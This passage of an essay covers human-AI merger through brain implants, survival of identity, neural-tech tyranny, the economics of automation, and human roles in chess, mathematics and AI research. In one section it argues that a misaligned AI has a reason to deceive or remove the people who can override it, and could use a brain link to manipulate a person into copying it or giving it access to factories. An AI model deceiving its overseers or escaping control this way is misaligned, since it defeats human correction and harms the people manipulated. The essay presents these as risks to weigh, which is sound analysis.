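Suppose an AI needs one minute to produce a plan and a doctor needs ten to check it. Together they take 11 minutes, 11 times as long as the AI alone. If a brain link then halves the doctor's time to five minutes, but a newer AI produces the plan in six seconds, together they take 5.1 minutes. That is 51 times as long as the newer AI alone, so the doctor has fallen further behind despite working twice as fast.

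niplav makes this objection in general terms. While an AI is worse than people at most of a task, the AI limits what the pair can do. Once it is better, the person does. A link that doubles human speed gives a one-time advantage, and the next doubling in the AI's speed cancels it. Firms and armies would then have the same reason to remove the human part of a merged system as they have to replace an ordinary employee.

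Musk replies that the brain's clever cortex spends most of its effort trying to satisfy the much simpler limbic system, which is involved in emotion and appetite. AI could be a third layer that serves the other two, with humans as its "source of will". On this view, people would not need to be fast, because they would supply the reasons for doing anything.

niplav thinks the comparison breaks down because the limbic system and the cortex are not like two optimisers with different goals. They also share one body and cannot leave it. An AI that could run on another computer would have an exit that the cortex lacks. Its makers might design it to serve human wishes anyway, but then good design would be keeping the human in charge, and people could have that benefit without an implant.

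Emulated people would not be slow, but competition could still change them. An emulation that kept its capacity for boredom, grief and long friendships might lose work to a version edited to remove them. If this continued long enough, little about the successful emulations might be human except their ancestry, and many people would call that replacement.

A law could require every important system to include a human part, however slow. But relying on such a law means giving up the claim that merger lets people keep up without legal protection. Rivalry between states would also make the law hard to enforce, as it does with limits on AI, and Buterin began by assuming that nobody could enforce those limits.

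### Would a link make AI safe, or expose the brain to it?

People can already use a keyboard to give an AI feedback, inspect its workings and tell it to stop. niplav argues that a brain link would make this faster but would not add a new way to align the AI. People don't need the link for safety if the AI is already aligned, and a misaligned AI has a reason to deceive or cut out anyone who can override it, because that person could stop it from pursuing its goals.

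This dilemma assumes, as niplav acknowledges, that the AI is a maximiser, a system that pursues some goal as far as it can. A less single-minded system might not treat the human as an obstacle, and faster supervision could then be valuable. Someone linked to the system might follow its reasoning as it happened and notice a plan going wrong, but only while that reasoning was slow enough and close enough to human concepts.

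A link that could write to the brain would carry a risk that a keyboard doesn't. People have long experience of resisting manipulation through speech, because other people have always tried it, but they have had no reason to develop defences against hostile signals sent directly to their neurons. niplav worries that a misaligned AI could use such a link to control a person, who might then copy the AI to other computers or give it access to factories. Restricting the link to a few brain areas would protect people only partly, since brain areas aren't isolated from one another.

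A device that only reads brain activity would avoid this danger. Neuralink's first product reads the motor cortex, but the company also plans a device called Blindsight that would write to the visual cortex so that blind people could see. Merge Labs intends to use ultrasound to both read and alter brain activity. The uses that would help people most may therefore be hard to separate from the dangerous ones.

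An attacker might not need to tamper with the neurons. In October 2026 Neuralink's engineers tested a feature that lets a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, imagine saying "Hey, Neuralink" and then state a task. Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI, takes over the computer and does it. This greatly increases independence for someone who cannot move or speak. But if the AI misbehaved, it would be acting in his name through a channel that other people took for his own voice. And if millions of people used the same software, one bad update could cause failures for all of them at once.

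Buterin replies that the alternative is worse. He argues that when people take part in every step of a decision, they have less reason to hand the high-level planning to a machine, so the machine is less likely to do something far from human values on its own. An augmented person also starts with human values, while an autonomous AI has whatever values its training produced. niplav accepts much of this. The essay suggests that trustworthiness declines roughly in order from living people to people with implants, emulations and AI imitations of people.

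Buterin may well be right that augmented people would be safer than an autonomous superintelligence, but creating them does not stop anybody from building one. Suppose, for illustration, that an autonomous superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a group of augmented people has a 4% chance. If the augmented people arrive first and prevent the autonomous system from being built, the risk falls from 10% to 4%. If the world gets both, and the risks are independent, the total risk rises to 13.6%.

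Whether augmented people would arrive first depends partly on who gets the implants. Researchers racing to build more powerful AI would want them as much as those trying to make it safe. niplav expects the gains to each side to cancel out, unless implants made people wiser as well as cleverer, or one company took a strong lead and supplied only safety researchers. A human with superhuman intelligence could also be dangerous, if the power made them arrogant or they could not cope with what they discovered.

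### Would the person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that people who merge with AI might die without noticing. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes her warning that microchips might be unable to support consciousness, in which case replacing the wrong parts of the brain would leave a body that behaved normally but felt nothing. Even if chips could support consciousness, she warns, after enough changes "the person who remains may not even be you".

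Imagine that surgeons replace 1% of a doctor's brain with machine parts every month. She seems the same after each operation, but after 100 months none of the original tissue is left. Anyone who thinks she has died must explain when it happened, or accept that dying can be a matter of degree. But few people would expect to survive if surgeons replaced their whole brain in one afternoon with a machine that had the same memories, so anyone who thinks the doctor has survived must explain why replacing it gradually makes a difference.

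Emulation makes the problem sharper. If a scan left the doctor unharmed, she and the emulation would both exist, and nobody would say that she had moved into the computer. It is hard to see how destroying her brain during the scan would change that. People who think survival consists in the continuation of memories, plans and character can reply that she would have two successors if her brain were left intact and one if it were destroyed, and that having such a successor is as good as ordinary survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that these psychological connections are what matter, whether or not the successor is the same person.

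Kurzweil's answer is easier to defend when the change is gradual. In the same Fortune collection, he says that humans are defined by expanding how they think. People do survive learning to read, and an adult has little in common with the infant she once was. This is persuasive for modest enhancements, and there is no good reason to think that a device for moving a cursor threatens anyone's identity. But modest enhancements would not let people keep up with a superintelligence. Merger would require radical changes to protect humanity, and it is most doubtful that a person would survive those.

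People who had merged could not tell us whether they had survived, because a replacement with the doctor's memories would sincerely say that she had. If Schneider is right and everyone merged, humanity could die out while every remaining mind insisted that no one had died. Under Bostrom's broad definition of humanity, this might not be a catastrophe if the new minds flourished. But it would be one of the worst outcomes for people who had hoped to live through the change themselves.

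### Could implants make tyranny permanent?

niplav also points to work from 2020 by a writer named Jack, who examined brain-computer interfaces as a possible cause of stable worldwide totalitarianism. Dictators have always had trouble finding out what their subordinates think. Citizens pretend to be loyal, and plotters can prepare a coup in private. A device that detected disloyalty would take away this protection, and one that could write to the brain might remove the wish to rebel.

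The government could start by fitting implants only in the soldiers, police and senior officials who might otherwise refuse its orders. Emulation would remove another safeguard, because many dictatorships have weakened or ended when the dictator died, and an emulated ruler would not age. Buterin's proposal might therefore help to produce the inescapable government he fears. A world government with all these tools could be a catastrophe of Bostrom's third kind, a dismal future with no way out.

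Present devices cannot do anything like this. The neuroscience researcher Anna Wexler, in an article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted, says that neural data currently can't really reveal private thoughts, and that whatever it does reveal is available by other means. A regime that wants to watch its citizens will learn much more from their phones. The danger grows as devices get better at reading and writing detailed thoughts, and the merger that advocates propose depends on that same ability.

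Engineers could provide some protection by building devices that physically cannot write to the brain, processing the signals inside the device instead of on a company's computers, and publishing the designs so that others can check them. Both Republican-led and Democratic-led American states have begun to pass laws on the privacy of neural data. These measures could work well in a democracy, but a totalitarian government would require devices without these protections.

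### Who would get a link, and could anyone refuse?

At the TED conference in April 2026, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told his audience that they would eventually choose to have a chip in their brains. He predicted that they would see a colleague get one first, hold out for a while, as many people did with smartphones, and then give in because the advantages were too great. He called the merger of humans and AI the next "major transition", a term from evolutionary biology for the joining of separate organisms into a larger one.

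If Phoenix is right, people would consent to merger only in a limited sense. The comparison with smartphones also understates the commitment, since anyone can put a phone away, but removing an implant takes surgery. An implant's maker may also stop supporting it, as the American company Second Sight did with its retinal implants around 2020 when it ran short of money, leaving users with ageing hardware in their eyes. Someone whose job, memory and friendships depended on an implant would find it hard to refuse if its maker raised the price or changed the terms.

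Employers might add to the pressure. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, warns that an implant connected to an office computer could record whether its user was concentrating, and that a two-way device could nudge a distracted user back to work. She doubts the public would tolerate employers who punished people for their thoughts, but people might accept the nudging, as they have accepted other kinds of monitoring at work.

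Musk hopes that implants will spread intelligence widely, but so far few companies are developing them. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion invested in 31 firms, with well over a quarter of it in Neuralink. Neuralink has connected its implant to AI from another of Musk's companies, and Merge Labs has a similar tie to OpenAI. If people could think competitively only with a rented model, whoever controlled the model would have more influence over them than any employer has today. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* describes one attempt at a cheaper device that needs no surgery, in which users would inhale nanoparticles and wear a headset. Such devices would widen access, but a company would still control the model.

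Some people would refuse to merge on principle, and others would be too poor, old or ill to do it. If merger worked as its advocates hope, those people would be in the position that Altman and Musk fear for all of humanity, sharing a planet with much cleverer beings who wanted some of the same things. The merged might treat them well, since they would once have been human and would have unmerged parents and friends. But a legal right to refuse would mean little unless people without implants could still earn a living and hold office, and the merged would have to agree to that.

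## Would human work stay necessary once machines could do it all?

People who refused to merge with machines could earn a living only if somebody still wanted their work. Economists study whether anybody would by modeling how people and machines produce things together as the machines improve. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, finds that people would still have jobs and wages, but that output would barely fall if they all stopped working. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, at Stanford, find that the tasks machines can't yet do will probably hold back growth for decades, which would keep human work valuable. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Restrepo describes the economy after automation is complete, while Jones and Tonetti describe the transition.

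### How easily machines can stand in for people

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 5% more computing for each hour of human work, so computing's share of their spending falls. If σ is 2, they use about 20% more, and its share rises. Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

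The table shows what happens when a firm keeps 100 units of human work and raises its machine input from 100 units to 1,000. In every row, output starts at 100 and half the income initially goes to people.

| σ | Output with 1,000 machine units | People's share of income | Output with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 182 | 91% | 200 |
| 1 | 316 | 50% | Unlimited |
| 2 | 433 | 24% | Unlimited |

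Pay per unit of human work rises in all three rows, so people and machines are complements in the ordinary sense that more of one raises the value of the other. Gross complementarity is a stronger condition that holds only in the top row, where people's share of income also rises and the amount of human work caps output no matter how many machines are added.

### An economy that can do any work with computers

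Restrepo's model starts with a simple equation for each kind of work, which people or computers can do:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work completed, L is the amount people do, and Q is the computing power, or compute, that firms devote to the work. The parameter α is the compute needed to reproduce one unit of human work. If α is 50, 100 units of compute do the work of two people. If nobody knows how to make a computer do the work, α is infinite.

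In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and he assumes that total compute grows without limit. The definition includes physical work because computers can control robots. He treats work that seems to need a human touch as work that takes a lot of compute. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human one.

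Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, so either people and machines do more and more of it or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges may be supplementary, though he says the boundary will depend on what people want in the future.

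If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, that work would become scarcer relative to everything else as compute grew. Its price would rise until firms found it profitable to use computers instead. Firms would therefore eventually automate all bottleneck work, although they might leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

This changes how human and machine inputs combine. Imagine a hospital whose output is the square root of the product of its decisions and its analyses. It has 100 doctors, who make one decision each, and Q units of compute, which perform one analysis each. As long as only doctors can make decisions, output is √(100 × Q). Because the two inputs multiply, the hospital would produce nothing without doctors.

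Now suppose software can make a decision using four units of compute. Each doctor is then equivalent to four extra units, so the hospital in effect has Q + 400 units to divide between decisions and analyses. Once it has enough compute to use the software, it maximizes output by splitting the total evenly, which yields (Q + 400)/4. Doctors and compute now add to output separately, so a hospital without doctors would still produce Q/4.

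| Compute | Output if only doctors can decide | Pay per doctor | Output if software can decide too | Pay per doctor | Doctors' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 2,600 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 250,100 | 1 | 0.04% |

(The last column is for the hospital whose software can decide. Where only doctors can, they always receive half.)

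Until it has 400 units of compute, the hospital doesn't use the software for decisions, because the compute is worth more in analyses. Pay doubles by then and stops rising afterward, however much richer the hospital becomes.

Restrepo proves that the change from multiplying to adding happens with any smooth way of combining tasks in which doubling all the work doubles output, not just this formula. In the long run the economy then grows as fast as its compute. If computers also do the science, it grows faster, at the growth rate of compute multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β at 2 and compute growing by 20% a year, output would grow by 30% a year. Output would explode only if compute did, but growth could continue with a shrinking population, because the number of human scientists would no longer limit discovery.

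### Why people would still have a wage

The usual argument that people will always have work rests on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the better one has limited time and gains most by spending it where its lead is greatest. Noah Smith's argument that people could keep well-paid jobs alongside superior AI applies the same principle, with compute as the AI's limited resource.

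Restrepo's model supports part of this. Compute is limited at any moment and has other uses, so a person who does a job frees some of it, and a competitive employer will pay for what the freed compute can produce. People therefore earn the most in work that would take the most compute to reproduce. If a nurse could either write a report, which would take one unit of compute, or calm a frightened patient, which would take 50, she should calm the patient. Her wage would equal the value of what 50 units of compute can produce.

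But comparative advantage doesn't give people any essential work of their own. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country usually makes both goods itself, and its own costs set the price the small country receives. Here the large country would be AI, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", and people would keep trading with it at prices set by its costs.

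People also would not get steadily rising wages by moving into work that firms had not automated. If hosts or potters earned more than it cost to reproduce their work with compute, employers would automate it. In the model, such work stays human because enough people are willing to do it that its price stays below that cost.

### How small labour's share could become

Since people can earn no more than the compute they replace, their share of total income cannot exceed

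C/(Q + C)

where Q is the economy's total compute and C is the compute needed to reproduce everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. Taking 10¹⁷ and a population of 8 billion, C is 8 × 10²⁶.

The world's computers can perform roughly 10²¹ operations per second, which puts the bound at more than 99.999%. It is this high because existing computers are far too few to replace everyone if each replacement needs about as much computing power as a brain. It does not predict workers' actual share today, which in the United States is a little under 60% of business income. The bound falls to 50% when total compute reaches 8 × 10²⁶ operations per second. At 10³⁰ it is about 0.08%, or between 0.008% and 0.8% across Restrepo's range for the brain.

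Compute grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and has grown about a thousandfold again since. If it kept growing a thousandfold every 18 years, it would reach 8 × 10²⁶ in about 35 years and 10³⁰ in 54. Labour's share could collapse much sooner if better algorithms did a person's work with far fewer operations than the brain uses.

A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to. They would produce 1% of what the economy produced before AI. If they had been earning less than that outside the zone, their move would increase total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses its resources as well as possible.

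The collapse in labour's share depends on several assumptions. A finite amount of compute must be enough to do every essential kind of work, and compute must keep growing faster than the amount of work people can do. Doubling both human work and compute must double output, and competition must make the payments for labour and compute equal to what each adds to output. The argument that workers gain also assumes that nothing except compute and human skill is scarce.

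Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of these in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo. They doubt that a machine could replace an athlete, because spectators value human struggle. But they show that this hardly matters for growth, which could continue without limit as long as machines could do a sufficient set of tasks. People might therefore remain irreplaceable in sport even if the rest of the economy no longer depended on their work.

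Their objection about materials is more damaging. If data centres need rare earth minerals, energy and space, doubling the workers and the compute may not double output. For Restrepo's results to hold, AI would have to find substitutes for those inputs too. Thompson and his co-authors also point out that as people grow richer, they spend more of their money on health care, education and entertainment. This could help workers if customers wanted people to provide those services.

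They are also less sure that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already use machines that make them more productive. In the imaginary hospital with 10,000 units of compute, doctors earn 5 each while only they can make decisions. If someone invented the decision software overnight, the doctors' pay would fall to 1, which is twice what they earned when the hospital had 100 units but 80% less than the day before. Restrepo also finds that when a lack of algorithms delays automation, pay drops suddenly once a worker's last protected task is automated. When a lack of compute delays it, pay adjusts gradually.

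The supply of compute is uncertain as well. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. The discussants also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at some of the work computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Doctors and warehouse inspectors could therefore keep their jobs long after machines had matched them in a laboratory.

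### When a few tasks hold back the rest

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) also allow a machine to replace a person completely within any one task. But the tasks are gross complements, so the scarcest ones limit total output. Their March 2026 draft sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.3. Studies of how easily machinery replaces labour mostly give values from 0.3 to 0.7, and these should put an upper limit on σ.

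The history of computers supports a low elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from around 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%. As computing became cheaper, people used far more of it but spent a smaller share of their income on it, as they would if computing and other inputs were gross complements.

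If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would multiply by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by 2%, and with σ at 0.3 by less than 1%. Cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer might account for a third of the economy. An unlimited supply of that would raise output by about 19% with σ at 0.3, by 50% with σ at 0.5, and to more than three times its present level with σ at 0.75. The low estimates therefore depend heavily on σ and on how much of the economy is automated. They also leave out the new technology that so much cognitive work would presumably produce. Jones and Tonetti include it in a fuller model, in which automation and research speed each other up.

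They set the pace of automation in that model by using ChatGPT to list the tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. The researchers calculate that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated 87% of private business's later productivity growth, because most of the gain came from moving more tasks to machines rather than improving machines at tasks they already did. These numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

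Jones presented updated forecasts in May 2026. The two main scenarios in his slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), differ in how fast machines improve. Jones took leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), and Restrepo has been on Anthropic's economic advisory council since 2025.

| | Machines improve as they have across the economy | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
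|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.7% a year |
| Later growth | About 3% a year late in the century | 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 |
| Income per person, compared with steady 2% growth | 15% higher in 2060 | 3.2 times as high in 2040 |

In the March draft, income in the faster scenario becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Physical limits would stop growth long before income became infinite, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would become extremely fast. The weak links still delay the explosion by about 40 years. Jones adds that weak links might not delay AI's harms in the same way.

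Long-run wages depend on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, those tasks become so scarce compared with everything else that nearly all income eventually goes to labour. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines, as in Restrepo's model. In the slower scenario, the two economies look the same for about 75 years, so people could not tell from decades of steady growth and healthy wages which one they were living in.

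Radiologists illustrate the early part of this path. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones explains that reading scans is only part of their job, and that automating three-quarters of a job can raise the pay for the rest. But he expects Uber drivers' wages to fall, because a self-driving car can do their whole job.

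### Could machines reach the remaining tasks sooner?

Jones and Tonetti suggest that for at least several decades people will probably still be caring for dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. A later draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper lowered σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, to 0.2. That would make the tasks machines can't yet do limit growth more, but the blogger replies that a low σ no longer protects workers once machines do those tasks too.

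That reply is correct, and it moves the argument to robots. Bayesian Investor argues that AI can now learn across many tasks, that the length of tasks it can complete has been rising quickly, and that the same will happen with physical work. The model's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they include little of this progress. But the evidence for rapid improvement is much stronger for computer work than for work in a patient's bedroom, and a forecast of 2030 requires cheap, reliable robots as well as capable software. The blogger treats the remaining work as mostly ordinary hardware engineering, which could still take a long time.

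Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the problem to the model's structure. New ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because removing one would be very profitable. The model also treats AI research like any other research, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself, and it has no digital workers whose number could grow as fast as investment allowed. Correcting any of these would probably bring full automation closer. Coey also suggests modelling AI that makes nurses and electricians better at their jobs instead of replacing them, which could ease the bottlenecks and speed up growth while human work remained essential.

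Other economists expect more moderate growth, even if AI improves rapidly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which they would still consider massive.

However, moderate growth would not prove that people were still necessary. Bayesian Investor expects weak links to remain after 2030, but mostly in things like energy supply. If growth were slow because the economy needed more power stations, and robots were building them, the slow growth would give human workers no leverage.

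### Wages, strikes and the cost of living

Workers have bargaining power when others would lose a lot if they stopped working. Suppose half the doctors in the imaginary hospital go on strike when it has 10,000 units of compute. If only doctors can make decisions, output falls from 1,000 to 707, a loss of 29%. If software can make them too, output falls from 2,600 to 2,550, a loss of 2%, and with a million units of compute the loss is 0.02%. The doctors' wage is still positive in every case. Restrepo makes the same comparison for all of society. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI they "would not be missed". Kulveit and colleagues fear that this loss of leverage will spread from the workplace to politics.

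In the version of Jones and Tonetti's model where some tasks always need people, output depends on human work alone once machines have made everything else abundant, so a strike by half the workforce would halve output. How widely people shared that bargaining power would depend on whether they could all learn the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat workers as interchangeable, but Restrepo gives them different skills and expects those whose tasks are automated last to earn large temporary premiums while others' pay falls. If the remaining tasks depended on a few thousand irreplaceable specialists, everyone else would have little protection.

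Both calculations assume that machines have had time to take over the strikers' work. A hospital might need months to install and test the software, so its doctors would at first have more leverage than the long-run figures suggest. Their leverage would be weaker in the next strike because the software would already be in place.

A positive wage may also be too small to live on. Restrepo's claim that workers won't end up poorer fails if people in the AI-free zone must compete with data centres for land and energy. Suppose a worker earns $60 a day and needs $40 for food and shelter. If data centres and solar farms push up the price of land and power until those necessities cost $80, the worker still has a comparative advantage and a job but can't survive on the pay.

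The human body runs on about 100 watts of food energy. If a machine could do a person's work on 20 watts, and energy were the only cost that mattered, employers would pay the person no more than the price of 20 watts. That wage would be positive, but it would cover only a fifth of the worker's food.

Restrepo expects AGI to make land and energy more plentiful. He argues that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, so people would be better off as a group. But more expensive land would benefit its owners, while workers with no land, savings or claim on the state would pay higher rent.

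## What happened to human partners in chess, mathematics and software

Economists have to guess how quickly machines will reach the last human tasks, but chess, mathematics and software offer more direct evidence. In all three fields, people kept working with machines that had overtaken them at much of the job. Human partners still made chess machines stronger for roughly two decades after a computer beat the world champion, until their contribution no longer showed in the results. Mathematicians and AI researchers still contribute, but their role is changing within months.

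### Chess after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Eight years later, a "freestyle" tournament on the Playchess website let entrants combine people and computers however they liked. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). They were rated 1685 and 1398, far below the grandmasters they beat, but they had three computers and used them well. Two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra were eliminated before the final stages, as ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reported.

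Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs were unusually good at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong machine alone, and even a strong player with a machine but a worse process.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers all eight freestyle events held from 2005 to 2008, and compares 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by chess programs (engines) playing without help. The study checked their moves against those of Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choices most often. But when the study ranked performances by the average size of their errors, freestyle entrants did slightly worse than the engines. The freestyle teams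 were very good at finding the best move, but the popular claim that they dominated engines in these years is overstated.

In teams of humans and chess programs, the human mostly decided which program to trust when two disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). Then engines became so strong that the human's choice no longer helped. Choosing between engines began to matter again once there were strong engines that worked on quite different principles, but by then a program was making the choice.

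A player who is weaker than the engine can still help by overruling it at the right moments. Suppose a player overrules an engine ten times in a game, and seven of the changes help while three hurt, each by the same amount. The team gains the value of four good changes. If the engine improves until only three of the ten changes help and seven hurt, the same player now harms the team as much as they used to help it, and should stop overruling the engine.

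### Where people have days to think

Human help should last longest in correspondence chess, where players may spend days on a move and the rules allow engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes what a person could once add. In one game, the engines of the time favoured castling, which led to an ending that neither side could win. Jon Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning ending, which was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new opening move that he had thought of and a computer had confirmed.

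Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship, but with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with a margin of 12. Edwards attributes the change to engines based on neural networks, which had become dominant in the previous two years. He thinks the main hope left for people is to manoeuvre slowly towards a distant goal. He tried this in the final and took 37 moves to force his opponent to advance one pawn by a single square. His plan needed the pawn to go two squares further, but forcing the next advance would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50.

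A player's preferences can also hurt their results. Edwards told American Chess Magazine (2023) that he now risked losing if he played the Kan Sicilian, an opening for Black that he loved.

The next final, from November 2022 to August 2025, produced 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins came about because the former champion A. S. Dronov died suddenly. The ten winners had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, called this outcome "perhaps paradoxical". Tani (2026), in a later report with the same title, found that 54% of the games in the following final had finished, all in draws.

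Human partners may still contribute something despite these draws. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play well enough, and if so, a human who made an engine slightly stronger would still draw. The Spectator notes that one leading contest between engines avoids this problem by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions. Matches from such positions between engines alone and engines with human partners would be a better test. But if human help cannot win a single game in a world championship, it adds very little at most, and a faster computer might well replace it.

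### Mathematics in 2026

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematical system Aletheia on 700 open problems from the work of Paul Erdős. Only 6.5% of its answers were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, so mathematicians had to sort a few good answers from many bad ones. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts this exactly six months after a language model first resolved even a somewhat famous problem.

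Alpöge contributed mathematical ideas as well as the question. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced that technique with a series of linked transformations, and Claude calculated how many the proof needed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right comparable case. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks.

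In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have solved the problem without Alpöge. An earlier attempt gives his claim some support. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff simply challenged an unreleased version of Claude to try the problem. Riemann had predicted where the relevant zeros of his function lie, and Claude raised the share proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%, but it did not find a full proof. However, Alpöge also had a method that OpenAI published in October, and perhaps a better model. Guidance from an exceptional mathematician probably mattered, but the next model may not need it.

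Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, in December, had a similar division of labour. The conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation into primes. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a team of AI agents, made the initial discovery and the later advances under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A week earlier, the same system had improved a 1992 guarantee on how quickly a computer can factor whole numbers. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Google's researchers built the system and gave it the opening prompt but had no further part in that proof. This shows that some research-level mathematics no longer needs a human guide, but the problems differ,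 so Pagano's guidance may still have been necessary for the Cohen–Lenstra proof.

People do even less of the work in large formal proofs, which are written in a language that a computer can check. The Riemann proof arrived as 17 million lines of one such language, Lean. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Because a computer can check the proof, nobody had to read it to know that it was correct. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that a team of mathematicians later reduced it to some 76,000 lines. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how several independently written versions of Lean's checker can guard against a bug in any one of them.

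The checker cannot establish that the theorem at the top of the file is the one people meant. On Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, agents have produced valid proofs of questions that somebody had translated wrongly into Lean, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Checking the statement is a tiny share of the work, but a mistake there can make the rest worthless.

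### AI research done by AI

Software engineers and AI researchers have moved from doing the work towards directing AI to do it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, meaning AI could do large parts of it under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

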